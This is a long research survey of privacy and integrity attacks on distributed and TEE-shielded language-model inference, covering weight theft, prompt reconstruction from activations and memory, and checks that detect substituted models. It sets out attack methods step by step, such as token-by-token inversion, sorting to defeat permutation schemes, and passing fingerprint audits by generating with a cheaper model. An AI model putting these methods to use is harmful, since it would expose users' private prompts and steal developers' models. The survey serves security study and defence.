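Saini and colleagues tried this on a simulation of TransLinkGuard. They added the shortcut with prepared noise, which they argued the system would need for large models. Recovering the order for one layer of Llama 3 8B took about 6 minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took about 101 minutes. The rebuilt Llama model got the same score as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 under the protection.

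Adding more noise vectors would only delay the attacker, because the time needed grows in proportion to their number. Memory also limits how many can be used, since a TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer for this model.

Checking the GPU's results might catch an attacker who feeds in artificial inputs. Soter and TSQP both run such checks, but they have a similar flaw. They mix test inputs with known answers into the real data and build each test from a fixed set of ten. In simulations, Saini and colleagues learned to recognise the tests, which would let a host answer them correctly and alter the other results.

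### Designs that have faced fewer attacks

Zhou and colleagues suggest a fix for the schemes they broke. It combines several columns with one another, and does the same with the rows, so that none of the original directions remain. Against Collapse, it lowered the accuracy of the stolen copies to the average for copies made from answers alone, although in one test the copy was still 31% more accurate than that. The researchers did not try to adapt Collapse to the new defence, and they say they cannot guarantee security.

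The repair is also slow. In the prototype, one block of BERT took about 900 milliseconds to process 768 tokens, and the GPU accounted for only 5 milliseconds of that. The TEE spent most of the rest moving data and undoing the scrambling. ArrowCloak was about as slow. Better software might reduce this time a lot, but a fast GPU helps little if the TEE takes most of the time.

*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, tries to solve this problem by letting scrambled activations pass through several layers before they return to the TEE. It mixes columns together and then reorders them, and reports speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier obfuscation schemes. Because SLIM mixes the columns, an attacker could not simply match each one to a public counterpart, as in ArrowMatch. Zhou and colleagues did not test SLIM, and there appears to be no published attack on it yet. That is weak evidence of security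 for a new design, since ArrowCloak also had no published attack until researchers looked for a pattern across columns.

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) keeps most of the sensitive calculations in SGX and sends others to the GPU in encrypted form. It was tested only on a cut-down, four-layer version of Llama 2. With an RTX 4090 gaming card, it produced 8.4 tokens a second, compared with 17.4 on the GPU alone and 1.8 entirely in the TEE. The paper lists a recent Intel Core processor, which lacks SGX, so the protected part may have run in a simulation.

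Nayan and colleagues tested SecureInfer against an attacker who sends queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. SecureInfer slightly randomises its answers, which made the copies much worse. The test did not measure whether a host could recover weights from the GPU's memory, which is the main risk of splitting a model. They also describe the split inconsistently. They say in the abstract that non-linear layers run inside SGX, but in their list of components, the activation functions run on the GPU.

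Other designers protect only an adapter. Cai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, propose a way for companies to rent out specialist knowledge, such as legal or financial procedures, without giving it away. Each company trains an adapter that runs in its own TEE, while a shared model runs on an ordinary GPU. With GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B, this was 8.1 to 11.9 times as fast as running everything in a TEE on the main processor, and it matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

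Cai and colleagues mainly report speed and accuracy, not attempts to steal the adapters. As in TEESlice, the exposed weights contain nothing private. The design's weak point may be the traffic between the two chips. A typical adapter only multiplies and adds, so someone who saw enough of its exact inputs and outputs could solve for its weights with ordinary algebra. To prevent this, the TEE would have to hide the inputs, the outputs or both with noise that does not repeat.

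All of these experiments also assume that the TEE itself is secure. An attacker who could read encrypted memory with a method like HyperTheft, or forge an attestation, might not need to break the split.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even a perfect TEE has to release the model's answers, and an attacker can train another model to imitate them. So researchers don't expect partial shielding to prevent all copying. They consider a split successful if the exposed weights give the attacker no advantage over someone who can only query the model.

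An attacker who steals weights from a node gets the original weights, or something very close to them, so the stolen model behaves like the original on every subject. Copying from answers produces a new model that imitates the original on the kinds of questions the copier asked. Zhang and colleagues say that copying usually takes tens of thousands of queries and is less accurate. Copies made from answers reached 62.5% in the Collapse tests, but those attackers had very little data, and someone who could collect far more answers would probably do better.

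A company that offers its model over the internet can watch for copying, limit the number of queries and close suspicious accounts. If the model runs on the attacker's own device, these controls work only if the TEE enforces them, and the attacker can run the model day and night. The host of a node in a shared network might not have to write any queries, because a host who can read other users' prompts and the model's answers can use them to train a copy.

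How much an attacker can learn about a model also depends on how detailed its answers are. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them showed only the model's final label, such as the name of an object in a photo, without confidence scores, which would have given an attacker more information. A language model similarly reveals more if it returns the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the text.

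### Models taken from phone apps

Models in phone apps have often been much easier to steal, because each one is a file inside the app. *Game of Arrows* lists several ways to get at a model, including unpacking an app's installation file, scanning memory and monitoring the connections between chips.

Researchers have known for years that models in mobile apps can be poorly protected. *SLIP* (2024), which proposes a provable way to split weights, cites an earlier large-scale study of the problem called *Mind your weight(s)*. Apps at that time mostly used small models for tasks such as image recognition, so the study is better evidence of developers' habits than of how well today's language models are protected. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on phone AI and defences against them, cites a proposal to replace the model file with generated program code, which would leave no separate file to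 copy, though the app would still contain the weights in some form.

Someone copied Gemini Nano from Chrome's files, so the problem has not gone away. Weight obfuscation would at least stop a thief who only knows how to copy a file. When Zhou and colleagues trained a copy from weights that were still scrambled, its accuracy averaged about 40%, worse than starting from the public model. But once someone publishes a tool that automates an attack like Collapse, a thief could use it without understanding the mathematics.

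## Recovering prompts from what a node can see

On a node that runs a whole model, such as a Darkbloom Mac, a host who gets past the software's protections can read users' prompts and the answers. In a network that splits a model by layers, hosts receive only activations, which are lists of numbers. In experiments, researchers have reconstructed the original prompts from these numbers, often with few or no errors.

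### From vectors to words

In Petals, the first node receives the vectors for the prompt's tokens. If the model is public, the host can download the table that pairs tokens with vectors and reverse the lookup. Suppose the table contains these rows:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| knee | (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) |
| left | (0.1, −0.7, 0.8) |
| pain | (−0.3, 1.1, 0.5) |

If the node receives (0.1, −0.7, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) and (−0.3, 1.1, 0.5), its host can read "left knee pain". The table for Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, but a computer can still search it quickly. The host can read the answer too, because each new token goes through the first node before the model produces the next one.

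The host of a later node can't look up tokens this way, because each layer changes the vectors and mixes in information from earlier tokens. But in most current language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, used this to recover prompts one token at a time:

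1. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model, up to the layer whose activations the node received, and keeps the token that matches the first vector.
2. The attacker puts every possible second token after the first and looks for a match with the second vector.
3. The attacker repeats this until the prompt is complete.

Recovering a 50-token prompt one token at a time, with a vocabulary of 128,000, takes at most 6.4 million attempts. Trying every possible prompt of that length would take about 10^255.

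Different machines round and add numbers in slightly different ways, so the matches are not exact and the attacker accepts a token if its activations are close enough. The attacker can also use a language model to predict likely next tokens and try those first, which reduces the search to about 100 tokens per position. Recovering a 50-token prompt then takes around two minutes instead of many hours.

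Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 prompts at six layers in each of two models. They recovered every prompt in full from Gemma 2 2B. With Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered all of them from layers 1 to 16, 99.9% from layer 21 and 99.7% from layer 26. They cut the prompts to 50 tokens to save computing time, but the attack also worked in a few tests with more than 200 tokens.

These results are consistent with a proof, cited in *What Does the Server See?* (2026), that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a language model. The proof implies that the layers don't erase the prompt, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone can recover the text efficiently.

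### Long prompts and deep layers

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested a different approach on much longer prompts. The attacker starts with blank vectors, runs them through the model's first layers and compares the result with the activations the node received. The attacker then adjusts the vectors to reduce the difference. After repeating this thousands of times, the attacker looks up the token closest to each vector in the model's embedding table.

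In deeper layers, these adjustments become so large that the search fails. Dong and colleagues solved this by building each vector from a fixed set of components and adjusting only the amount of each. For Llama 3 8B, this means adjusting about 4,000 numbers per token, compared with more than 120,000 in an older method that gave every token in the vocabulary its own score.

They first tested these attacks on a 32-layer version of Llama 2, using 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens each. The F1 score in the table combines the share of recovered tokens that were correct with the share of the original tokens that the attacker recovered.

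| Layer observed | Average F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2% | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6% | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3% | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0% | 4.0% |

Prompts were therefore harder to recover exactly from deeper layers, but even the last layer revealed more than half of a typical prompt. Thomas and colleagues did much better at similar depths, probably because they tested actual tokens instead of searching for vectors that might not match any token.

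Dong and colleagues also tried to recover long prompts from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets. With the best settings, the average F1 score was 97.9% for descriptions of mental health problems, 96.7% for other medical questions and 92–95% for programming tasks. One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens scored 86.9%. They recovered none of the long prompts exactly, but the mistakes often did little to hide the meaning, as when "friend" became "boyfriend".

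Using a larger model did not prevent the attack. The researchers reached an F1 score of 88.3% on mental health prompts with Llama 3.3 70B, although the attack took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the smaller model. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, was especially easy to attack. The researchers recovered exact copies of 64% of the long prompts in one programming dataset, even though they again observed only the middle layer.

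How much of a prompt an attack can recover also depends on the type of text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) tested one attack on activations from the sixth layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The attack recovered every token of clinical notes written from templates, but only 65% of the tokens in computer code and 63% in Wikipedia text. Templates make text easier to guess, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on notes a doctor had written freely.

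### When the host does not know the weights

The attacks by Thomas and colleagues, and the two by Dong and colleagues described so far, need the weights of every layer before the point where the attacker observes the activations. In Petals, any host can download those weights. But if a network split a model whose weights were secret, a host in the middle would have only its own slice and could not run test prompts through the earlier layers.

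Dong and colleagues also tested attacks that don't require the model's weights. In one, the attacker collects examples of text and the activations it produces, then trains a second model to translate activations back into text. The host of a node could gather these examples by sending requests as a customer and recording the activations when those requests reached the node. This would be harder if the network chose nodes at random, but a patient host could keep sending requests.

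The translation method works best on prompts that resemble the training examples. On short instructions similar to those in training, Dong and colleagues recovered 61% of the prompts exactly, with an F1 score of 96.9%. On prompts from another dataset, which averaged 89 tokens, they recovered 13% exactly and the F1 score fell to 65.8%. When they trained the translator on general text for a 70-billion-weight model, the best score was 90.8% for mental health prompts and 60.4% for programming prompts.

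Another attack relies on many private models being fine-tuned versions of public ones. Dong and colleagues could almost always identify the public model from the activations alone. They then trained a copy of it to produce similar activations and used the copy to search for the prompt. This was much less successful, with a best F1 score of 43.4% against a medical version of Llama 3. Fine-tuning seems to protect prompts better here than it protected weights in the attacks on partial shielding, where the attacker could see a scrambled version of the private weights.

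Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) also tested attacks under different conditions in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*. Two of their attacks reconstructed more than 90% of the prompt, and a third, under tighter constraints, typically reconstructed more than 50%. Keeping the weights secret may therefore reduce the leak, but half a prompt can easily include a name or a diagnosis.

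### Shuffling the numbers

Some researchers have tried to hide activations by shuffling them. In the Secure Transformer Inference Protocol (STIP), the model's developer gives the user a secret order for the numbers in each activation vector. The server that runs the model receives weights shuffled to match, so it gets the right result without learning the original order.

Suppose a token's vector is (3, −1, 2) and one column of weights is (1, 4, 2). The correct product is

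3·1 + (−1)·4 + 2·2 = 3.

If the user shuffles the vector to (2, 3, −1) and the developer shuffles the weights to (2, 1, 4), the server computes

2·2 + 3·1 + (−1)·4 = 3.

Shuffling the data adds almost no work and does not change the model's answers. The number of possible orders also grows extremely fast, from 6 for three numbers to about 10^2567 for 1,000, according to *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a post by Pal, Choi and colleagues, who broke the method. Dria's *Towards Feasible, Private, Distributed LLM Inference*, which promotes STIP for decentralised networks, says it is "impossible to recover raw inputs from permuted data" without the secret order.

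An attacker doesn't need the secret order, though. Sorting either the original vector (3, −1, 2) or the shuffled vector (2, 3, −1) from smallest to largest gives (−1, 2, 3). The attacker can therefore repeat the token-by-token search, sorting both vectors before comparing them. Dria suggests changing the order regularly, but the sorted list would stay the same, so this would not help against an attacker who knows the model.

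The attack would fail if many tokens had the same numbers in different orders, but Thomas and colleagues found that this almost never happens. They recovered more than 99% of prompts from the earlier layers when only the numbers within each vector were shuffled, and slightly fewer from later layers.

Some schemes also shuffle the order of the tokens. This does not help much either, because only the first token's vector depends on no earlier token, so the attacker can identify it. Only one of the remaining vectors then fits as the second token, and so on. With both kinds of shuffling, Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.0–99.9% of prompts exactly from Gemma and 97.6–98.9% from Llama.

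They concluded that STIP and two similar schemes, Centaur and PermLLM, were insecure. *PermLLM* (2024) had acknowledged that an attacker could in theory try every possible input and compare the sets of numbers, but said this would take exponential computing power. It did not consider that an attacker could identify one token at a time. The attack on PermLLM works for any party that receives the shuffled activations, though it reveals nothing new if that party is the user who wrote the prompt.

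STIP and Centaur also gave a mathematical argument based on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of data are related. According to the theorem, a vector that has been transformed by random weights and shuffled is, on average, less correlated with the original than a single number computed from the original with random weights. STIP and Centaur concluded that the shuffled vector reveals very little, but a single number can be enough to identify one of 128,000 tokens. The theorem also treats each vector separately, while the attack depends on how tokens affect the ones after them.

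The case against STIP and Centaur is less complete than these success rates suggest, because the attacker in the experiments knew the weights. A STIP server has only shuffled weights and does not receive the token table. Thomas and colleagues describe two ways the server could still get a table. In many models, the matrix that produces the output is also the token table, so the server already has a shuffled copy. Otherwise, the server could build its own table from vectors in users' requests. It would presumably still have to work out which token each vector stood for, perhaps from how often the vector appeared.

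The designers of the three schemes do not appear to have published a reply. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026), which proposes a different way to disguise activations, cites the attack. Thomas and colleagues did not break one kind of shuffling, in which any number can move to any position in any token's vector.

*Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of this work, also proposes a defence called Cascade, which divides the tokens of a prompt among several nodes so that no node receives the activations for all of them. This makes the search much harder, because a host whose node lacks the two tokens before one it can see has to guess all three together. For a vocabulary of 128,000, that means about 2 × 10^15 combinations. Cascade was much faster than cryptographic methods and resisted the attacks its designers tried, but they acknowledge that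 it has no cryptographic guarantee. It also depends on hosts not pooling their activations, which would be hard to ensure on a home network if one person could enrol several machines.

### Adding noise

Small random changes to the activations could make them harder to match to tokens, but they can also worsen the model's answers. Thomas and colleagues tested several changes on Gemma 2 2B. The results below are for the layer where the attack worked best. Text similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attacker recovered the prompt perfectly. The last column compares the model's score on a general benchmark with its normal score.

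| Change | Similarity, no shuffling | Similarity, numbers and tokens shuffled | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Small noise in the input vectors | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Ten times as much noise | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| A random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

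The scores above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. Noise alone protected the prompt poorly, even when there was enough of it to make the model almost useless. A little noise combined with shuffling worked well, but the researchers warn that a better attack might defeat it. That warning is worth taking seriously because the obfuscation schemes for weights were broken.

Dong and colleagues also got poor results when they added noise without shuffling. At one noise level, Llama 3 8B's score on a test of general knowledge fell below 40%, while the attack worked almost as well as before. More noise stopped the attack but made the model's answers no better than guesses. They recommend confidential virtual machines instead, and say homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is still too slow.

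*SpliTEE* avoids this trade-off by removing the noise before it can affect the answer. Like the designs that Saini and colleagues attacked, it sends masked data to an ordinary GPU for the large matrix multiplications and runs the rest of the model inside Intel TDX. It lets the GPU's operator know the weights because it aims to hide the prompt from a service provider that owns the model.

The amount of noise is based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. In its basic form, the guarantee is

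Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here M is the process that adds noise, x and x′ are two possible inputs, and S is any set of outputs. If ε is small, an observer sees nearly the same thing whichever input the user sent. With ε = 1, one input can make an observation at most about 2.7 times as likely as the other, but with ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees little privacy. In one test, Dong and colleagues used ε = 5,000, and their attack worked as well as it did without noise.

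SpliTEE cannot make ε arbitrarily small, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With seven significant digits, adding noise of 1,000 to 0.1234567 gives 1,000.123, and subtracting the noise leaves 0.123. If the noise is 1,000,000, the original number disappears completely. SpliTEE calculates an upper limit on such errors and sets ε to keep them too small to affect the answers. It reports no loss of quality at suitable settings. Slalom, an older design that hides data with random masks, loses some accuracy because it has to round the numbers first.

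The tests used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Without noise, an attacker who trained a model on the data sent to the GPU could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy. Adding noise left the attacker no better off than someone guessing the common words that unrelated prompts share. The system was almost twice as fast as running the whole model inside TDX and up to 43% faster than Slalom.

SpliTEE is the most promising use of noise among these experiments, but it is less suited to a home. It assumes that whoever runs the GPU follows the rules and only tries to read the data. It also needs a server processor with TDX, so a host who forged an attestation with TEE.fail could receive the prompt directly, without removing any noise.

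### Prompts left behind in memory

A prompt can stay in a machine's memory after the user has received the answer, because programs normally release memory without erasing it. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from several makers, including Apple and AMD, that let one program read data another had left in the GPU's fast local memory. The researchers used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers.

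*The Illusion of Local Privacy* looked for similar leftovers in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers. The researchers put a unique random string in each prompt and searched the program's memory after it answered. Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the string. When 12 users sent requests one after another to the same running program, the researchers later found text from 11 of them, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 megabytes.

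The copies came from ordinary steps in handling a request. The program unpacks the incoming message, inserts the user's text into a template and makes a new copy whenever the text outgrows its space in memory. It then releases the old copies without clearing them.

The researchers changed the program to erase some of this data, along with the key-value cache. The number of copies fell to 78 and the total to about 3.35 megabytes, but text from 11 of the 12 users was still there. Erasing the cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, but it was difficult to find every place where the program had copied the prompt.

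Moving part of the work to a GPU didn't solve the problem either. In a test with Qwen3.5 9B, the researchers found nine test strings in the computer's main memory after one request and 16 after two more. After shutting down the program, they found none in the memory they could examine, although data may have survived elsewhere in the memory chips. Restarting the program between users might therefore help, but the node would have to load the model again each time.

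The attacker in these tests was another program running under the same user account, without administrative control. A host with full control could search the memory at least as easily, unless the operating system prevented it, as macOS is supposed to do for Darkbloom. Because data is left over in memory, someone who breaks into a node in the evening may be able to read prompts from the afternoon.

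The plain-text prompts the study found on disk came from LM Studio, a popular application for running models at home. A setting called logSensitiveData was on in the tested installation, and the prompts were still in a log file days later. After the researchers turned the setting off and restarted the application, new prompts did not appear in the files they examined. They found no saved prompts in the files of Ollama, a similar application.

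Another user of the same node may also be able to recover a conversation. llama.cpp has an optional feature that saves a conversation's state and reloads it later. The feature checked that a user had a valid key for the server, but not that the conversation belonged to that user. In all 200 attempts, the researchers loaded one user's conversation from another user's account. When they asked the model to continue the conversation, it output the first user's secret string in 126 cases.

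A user can also learn about other people's prompts from how quickly a node responds. llama.cpp can reuse cached work when a new prompt starts with the same text as a previous one. With Qwen3.5 9B, the first token arrived after 47 milliseconds when the opening text was in the cache and 1,150 milliseconds when it was not. An attacker could use this difference to check whether someone had sent a particular opening, and the method worked over the internet too.

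Deleting the text of a conversation may not protect it if the model also stores the conversation in another form. Some newer models keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises the earlier text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that an observer could infer private facts from this state after the conversation had moved on to public subjects. Under some conditions, measurements of a GPU's total power use also revealed private content, so dividing the GPU's memory between users would not fully separate them.

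## Detecting altered models and false outputs

A host can also harm users by returning an answer that the promised model did not produce. Attestation does not rule this out, so researchers have built and tested ways to check the model or its output directly.

Tampering can take four forms:

- The host can substitute a cheaper model on some or all requests.
- The host can run the right model but compress it more heavily than promised, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.
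- The host can change the weights so that the model behaves normally except on chosen inputs, such as questions about one company.
- The host can leave the model alone and edit the text, either by adding hidden instructions to the prompt or by rewriting the answer.

A host who wants to cut costs has a reason to replace or compress the model often, while someone who wants to influence users may need to alter only a few answers.

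Evidence suggests that some unofficial resellers of commercial models already substitute different ones. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (services that each claimed to provide a particular model) from three such resellers. Eleven failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering, which the researchers treat as evidence of substitution, not proof. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These resellers were not home networks, but they had the same opportunity to cut costs unseen.

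### Why honest machines disagree

One way to check a host is to rerun the request on a trusted machine and compare the answers, but these often differ even when the host is honest, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

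GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. Different splits give slightly different results. These small differences can change which token ranks highest, and every later token depends on the one chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated GPU runs differed from the original.

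A useful check therefore has to tolerate rounding differences without also tolerating a cheaper model.

### Asking other nodes

A network can send each request to several nodes and compare the results, but this multiplies the cost. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes a cheaper method, in which the checking nodes receive the finished answer and process all its tokens in one pass, as in prefill. The paper puts the cost of checking at about 1% of the cost of normal inference.

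A checker might copy another node's result instead of doing the work itself. To prevent this, each node first publishes a commitment, which fixes its result without revealing it, and the nodes reveal their results only after all of them have committed. The design assumes that most of the network's checkers are honest.

That assumption is risky in a network that accepts strangers' computers. Suppose one person controls 30% of the nodes, and the coordinator picks three checkers at random and accepts the majority's verdict. The chance that this person controls at least two of the three is

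3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

If the attacker enrols more machines and reaches 60%, the chance rises to 64.8%. Attestation can require a real machine for each extra identity, unless the attacker has a stolen attestation key. Agreement among the nodes also means little if they have all installed the same faulty update.

Repetition has a privacy cost as well. Every checker needs the prompt, so three checkers put the user's text in three more homes.

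### Fingerprints of activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, check a model's activations instead of its text. Saving all the activations would take too much space, so the node saves a compact fingerprint of them:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the node takes the activations from the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest values. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones.
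2. It encodes these values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
3. A verifier with the same model runs the prompt and answer through it in one pass and calculates the activations again.
4. The verifier compares the two sets of values. Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and separate digits for the detail. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits are too far apart.

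Ong and colleagues tested this with models of 8 to 70 billion weights. Their results are more relevant to home networks than most because they used RTX 4090 gaming cards as well as A100 data-centre GPUs. The table shows the worst results for honest machines and the closest that tampering came to passing.

| Comparison | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs | At most 20 |
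| Same model with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid discussing poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The experiments produced no false alarms or missed cases. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in these experiments, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Creating the fingerprint took only 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights.

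TOPLOC has trouble detecting smaller changes. Ong and colleagues could only narrowly distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations, and they did not test compression of the key-value cache. They also expect minor edits to prompts or weights to be hard to detect. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) found that TOPLOC caught 82.6% of a wider range of attacks. It detected the taco instruction well but was worse at detecting swapped names or adjectives in the prompt and noise added to early layers, which may barely affect the last layer.

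Baser and colleagues promote a competing method, which caught 96%. The node commits to activations from every layer, and the verifier then chooses some layers to check. This added about 1% to the node's running time, and the verifier needed no GPU, whereas TOPLOC's verifier needed 71 gigabytes of GPU memory. But the verifier can catch errors only in the layers it checks. If it always checked the same ones, a host could cheat in the others, so the researchers add randomly chosen layers.

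A more basic gap is that activation fingerprints do not show how the text was produced. A host can use a small model to write the answer, run that answer once through the promised model, and submit the genuine fingerprints from that run. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this. The same trick would work for an answer the host had edited by hand.

### Checking each choice of token

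DiFR closes this gap by checking how the node chose each token. Language models normally choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

In the version that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the highest total. For example:

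| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| coffee | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| water | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An honest node should choose "coffee". The verifier subtracts the returned token's total from the highest total, which gives a gap of 0 for "coffee", 0.3 for "tea" and 1.6 for "water". Rounding can cause small gaps when two totals are close, but large gaps should be rare. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

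Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion, on A100 and H200 data-centre GPUs. More than 98% of tokens matched when the node was honest. The table gives results for the largest model, which was the hardest to check. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered setup looks more suspicious than a batch from an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

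| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Key-value cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slightly more random choices | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The test detected the 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 1,000 tokens and the compressed cache from 10,000, with false alarms limited to 1% in both cases. Compression takes many tokens to detect because a compressed model usually picks the same token as the original. A batch of 10,000 tokens may contain dozens of answers, so the test can detect a misconfigured node without identifying which answers were wrong.

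The node does no extra work for this check. The verifier runs the model once over the finished text, often processing tokens three to five times as fast as the model generates them. This saves computation, but far less than would be expected from VeriLLM's 1% figure. Spot checks reduce the total computation because a large enough sample will expose a node that always uses a compressed model.

A second version of DiFR compares activations. The node and the verifier use the same random matrix to shrink thousands of activations to a few numbers, then measure the distance between the results. This detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and sent 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, but it doesn't check how the node chose its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheating node would have to run the correct model anyway to produce valid fingerprints. That seems too optimistic,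 because the node could have a small model write the answer and then run the correct model over it once, which is cheaper than writing the answer with the correct model.

The token check requires the model's weights, the node's exact method of choosing tokens and control of the seed. A user who can't control the seed can instead ask the node always to choose the most likely token, which involves no randomness. But a dishonest host could recognise such requests and use the genuine model only for them.

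Karvonen and colleagues used that approach to test five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two providers gave results consistent with their advertised settings, and the other three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider can therefore fail the check because of an undocumented setting rather than cheating.

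Neither TOPLOC nor DiFR reports results for Macs. Darkbloom's public models would make such checks possible, but someone would first need to measure how much results from Macs running the model correctly differ from one another and from those of the verifier's machine.

### Judging the text alone

Many services return only text, with no fingerprints or seed. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this situation. It still requires a copy of the promised model, but the provider does not have to cooperate:

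1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses the promised model to measure how surprising each answer is.
2. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. This allows for honest differences in settings that affect all the answers.
3. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising, at more than three standard deviations above what the model would expect. If there are too many, the provider fails.

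The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8 27B or Gemma 4 31B. The table shows how often the test detected substitution of the Qwen model, with answers of up to 400 tokens. The columns give the share of requests that went to the substitute.

| Substitute | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
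| Qwen3.6 27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6 27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

A substitute model from another family is easy to detect, but the previous version of the same model can be nearly undetectable. Compression is also hard to detect. Endpoints using 4-bit weights almost always passed the test when answers were short. With longer answers, the 4-bit Qwen endpoints still passed, while the 4-bit Gemma endpoints failed in 2–53% of audits. The test was better at detecting extra instructions. It flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

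Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Two older tests never detected the 10% substitution when Mei and colleagues adapted them to allow for the same range of honest settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that token probabilities, when a provider supplies them, give stronger evidence than text.

Hosts can also prepare for these audits. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a provider that recognises known test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained weak models to imitate stronger ones well enough to pass several identification tests. Test prompts that look ordinary are harder to recognise, but imitation remains a problem for any test based only on text.

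### Checking the model inside a device

A vendor that installs a model on a customer's device may want to check that nobody has replaced it. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a watermark, a hidden pattern that the vendor trains into each layer. When a layer processes certain secret inputs, its activations contain a signature specific to the device.

The model runs on the ordinary processor, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the secret inputs and the expected signatures. After every 100 tokens, the TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory and runs them on the secret inputs. If any signature is wrong, the TEE resets the device. Between checks, the system watches for changes to the memory that holds the model.

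The researchers tested six models with 1 to 15 billion weights on an eight-core Arm processor. Every watermarked layer passed, and no layer of an unmarked model did. The checks slowed the device by 8–9% on average, while running the whole model inside the TEE would slow it by several hundred percent.

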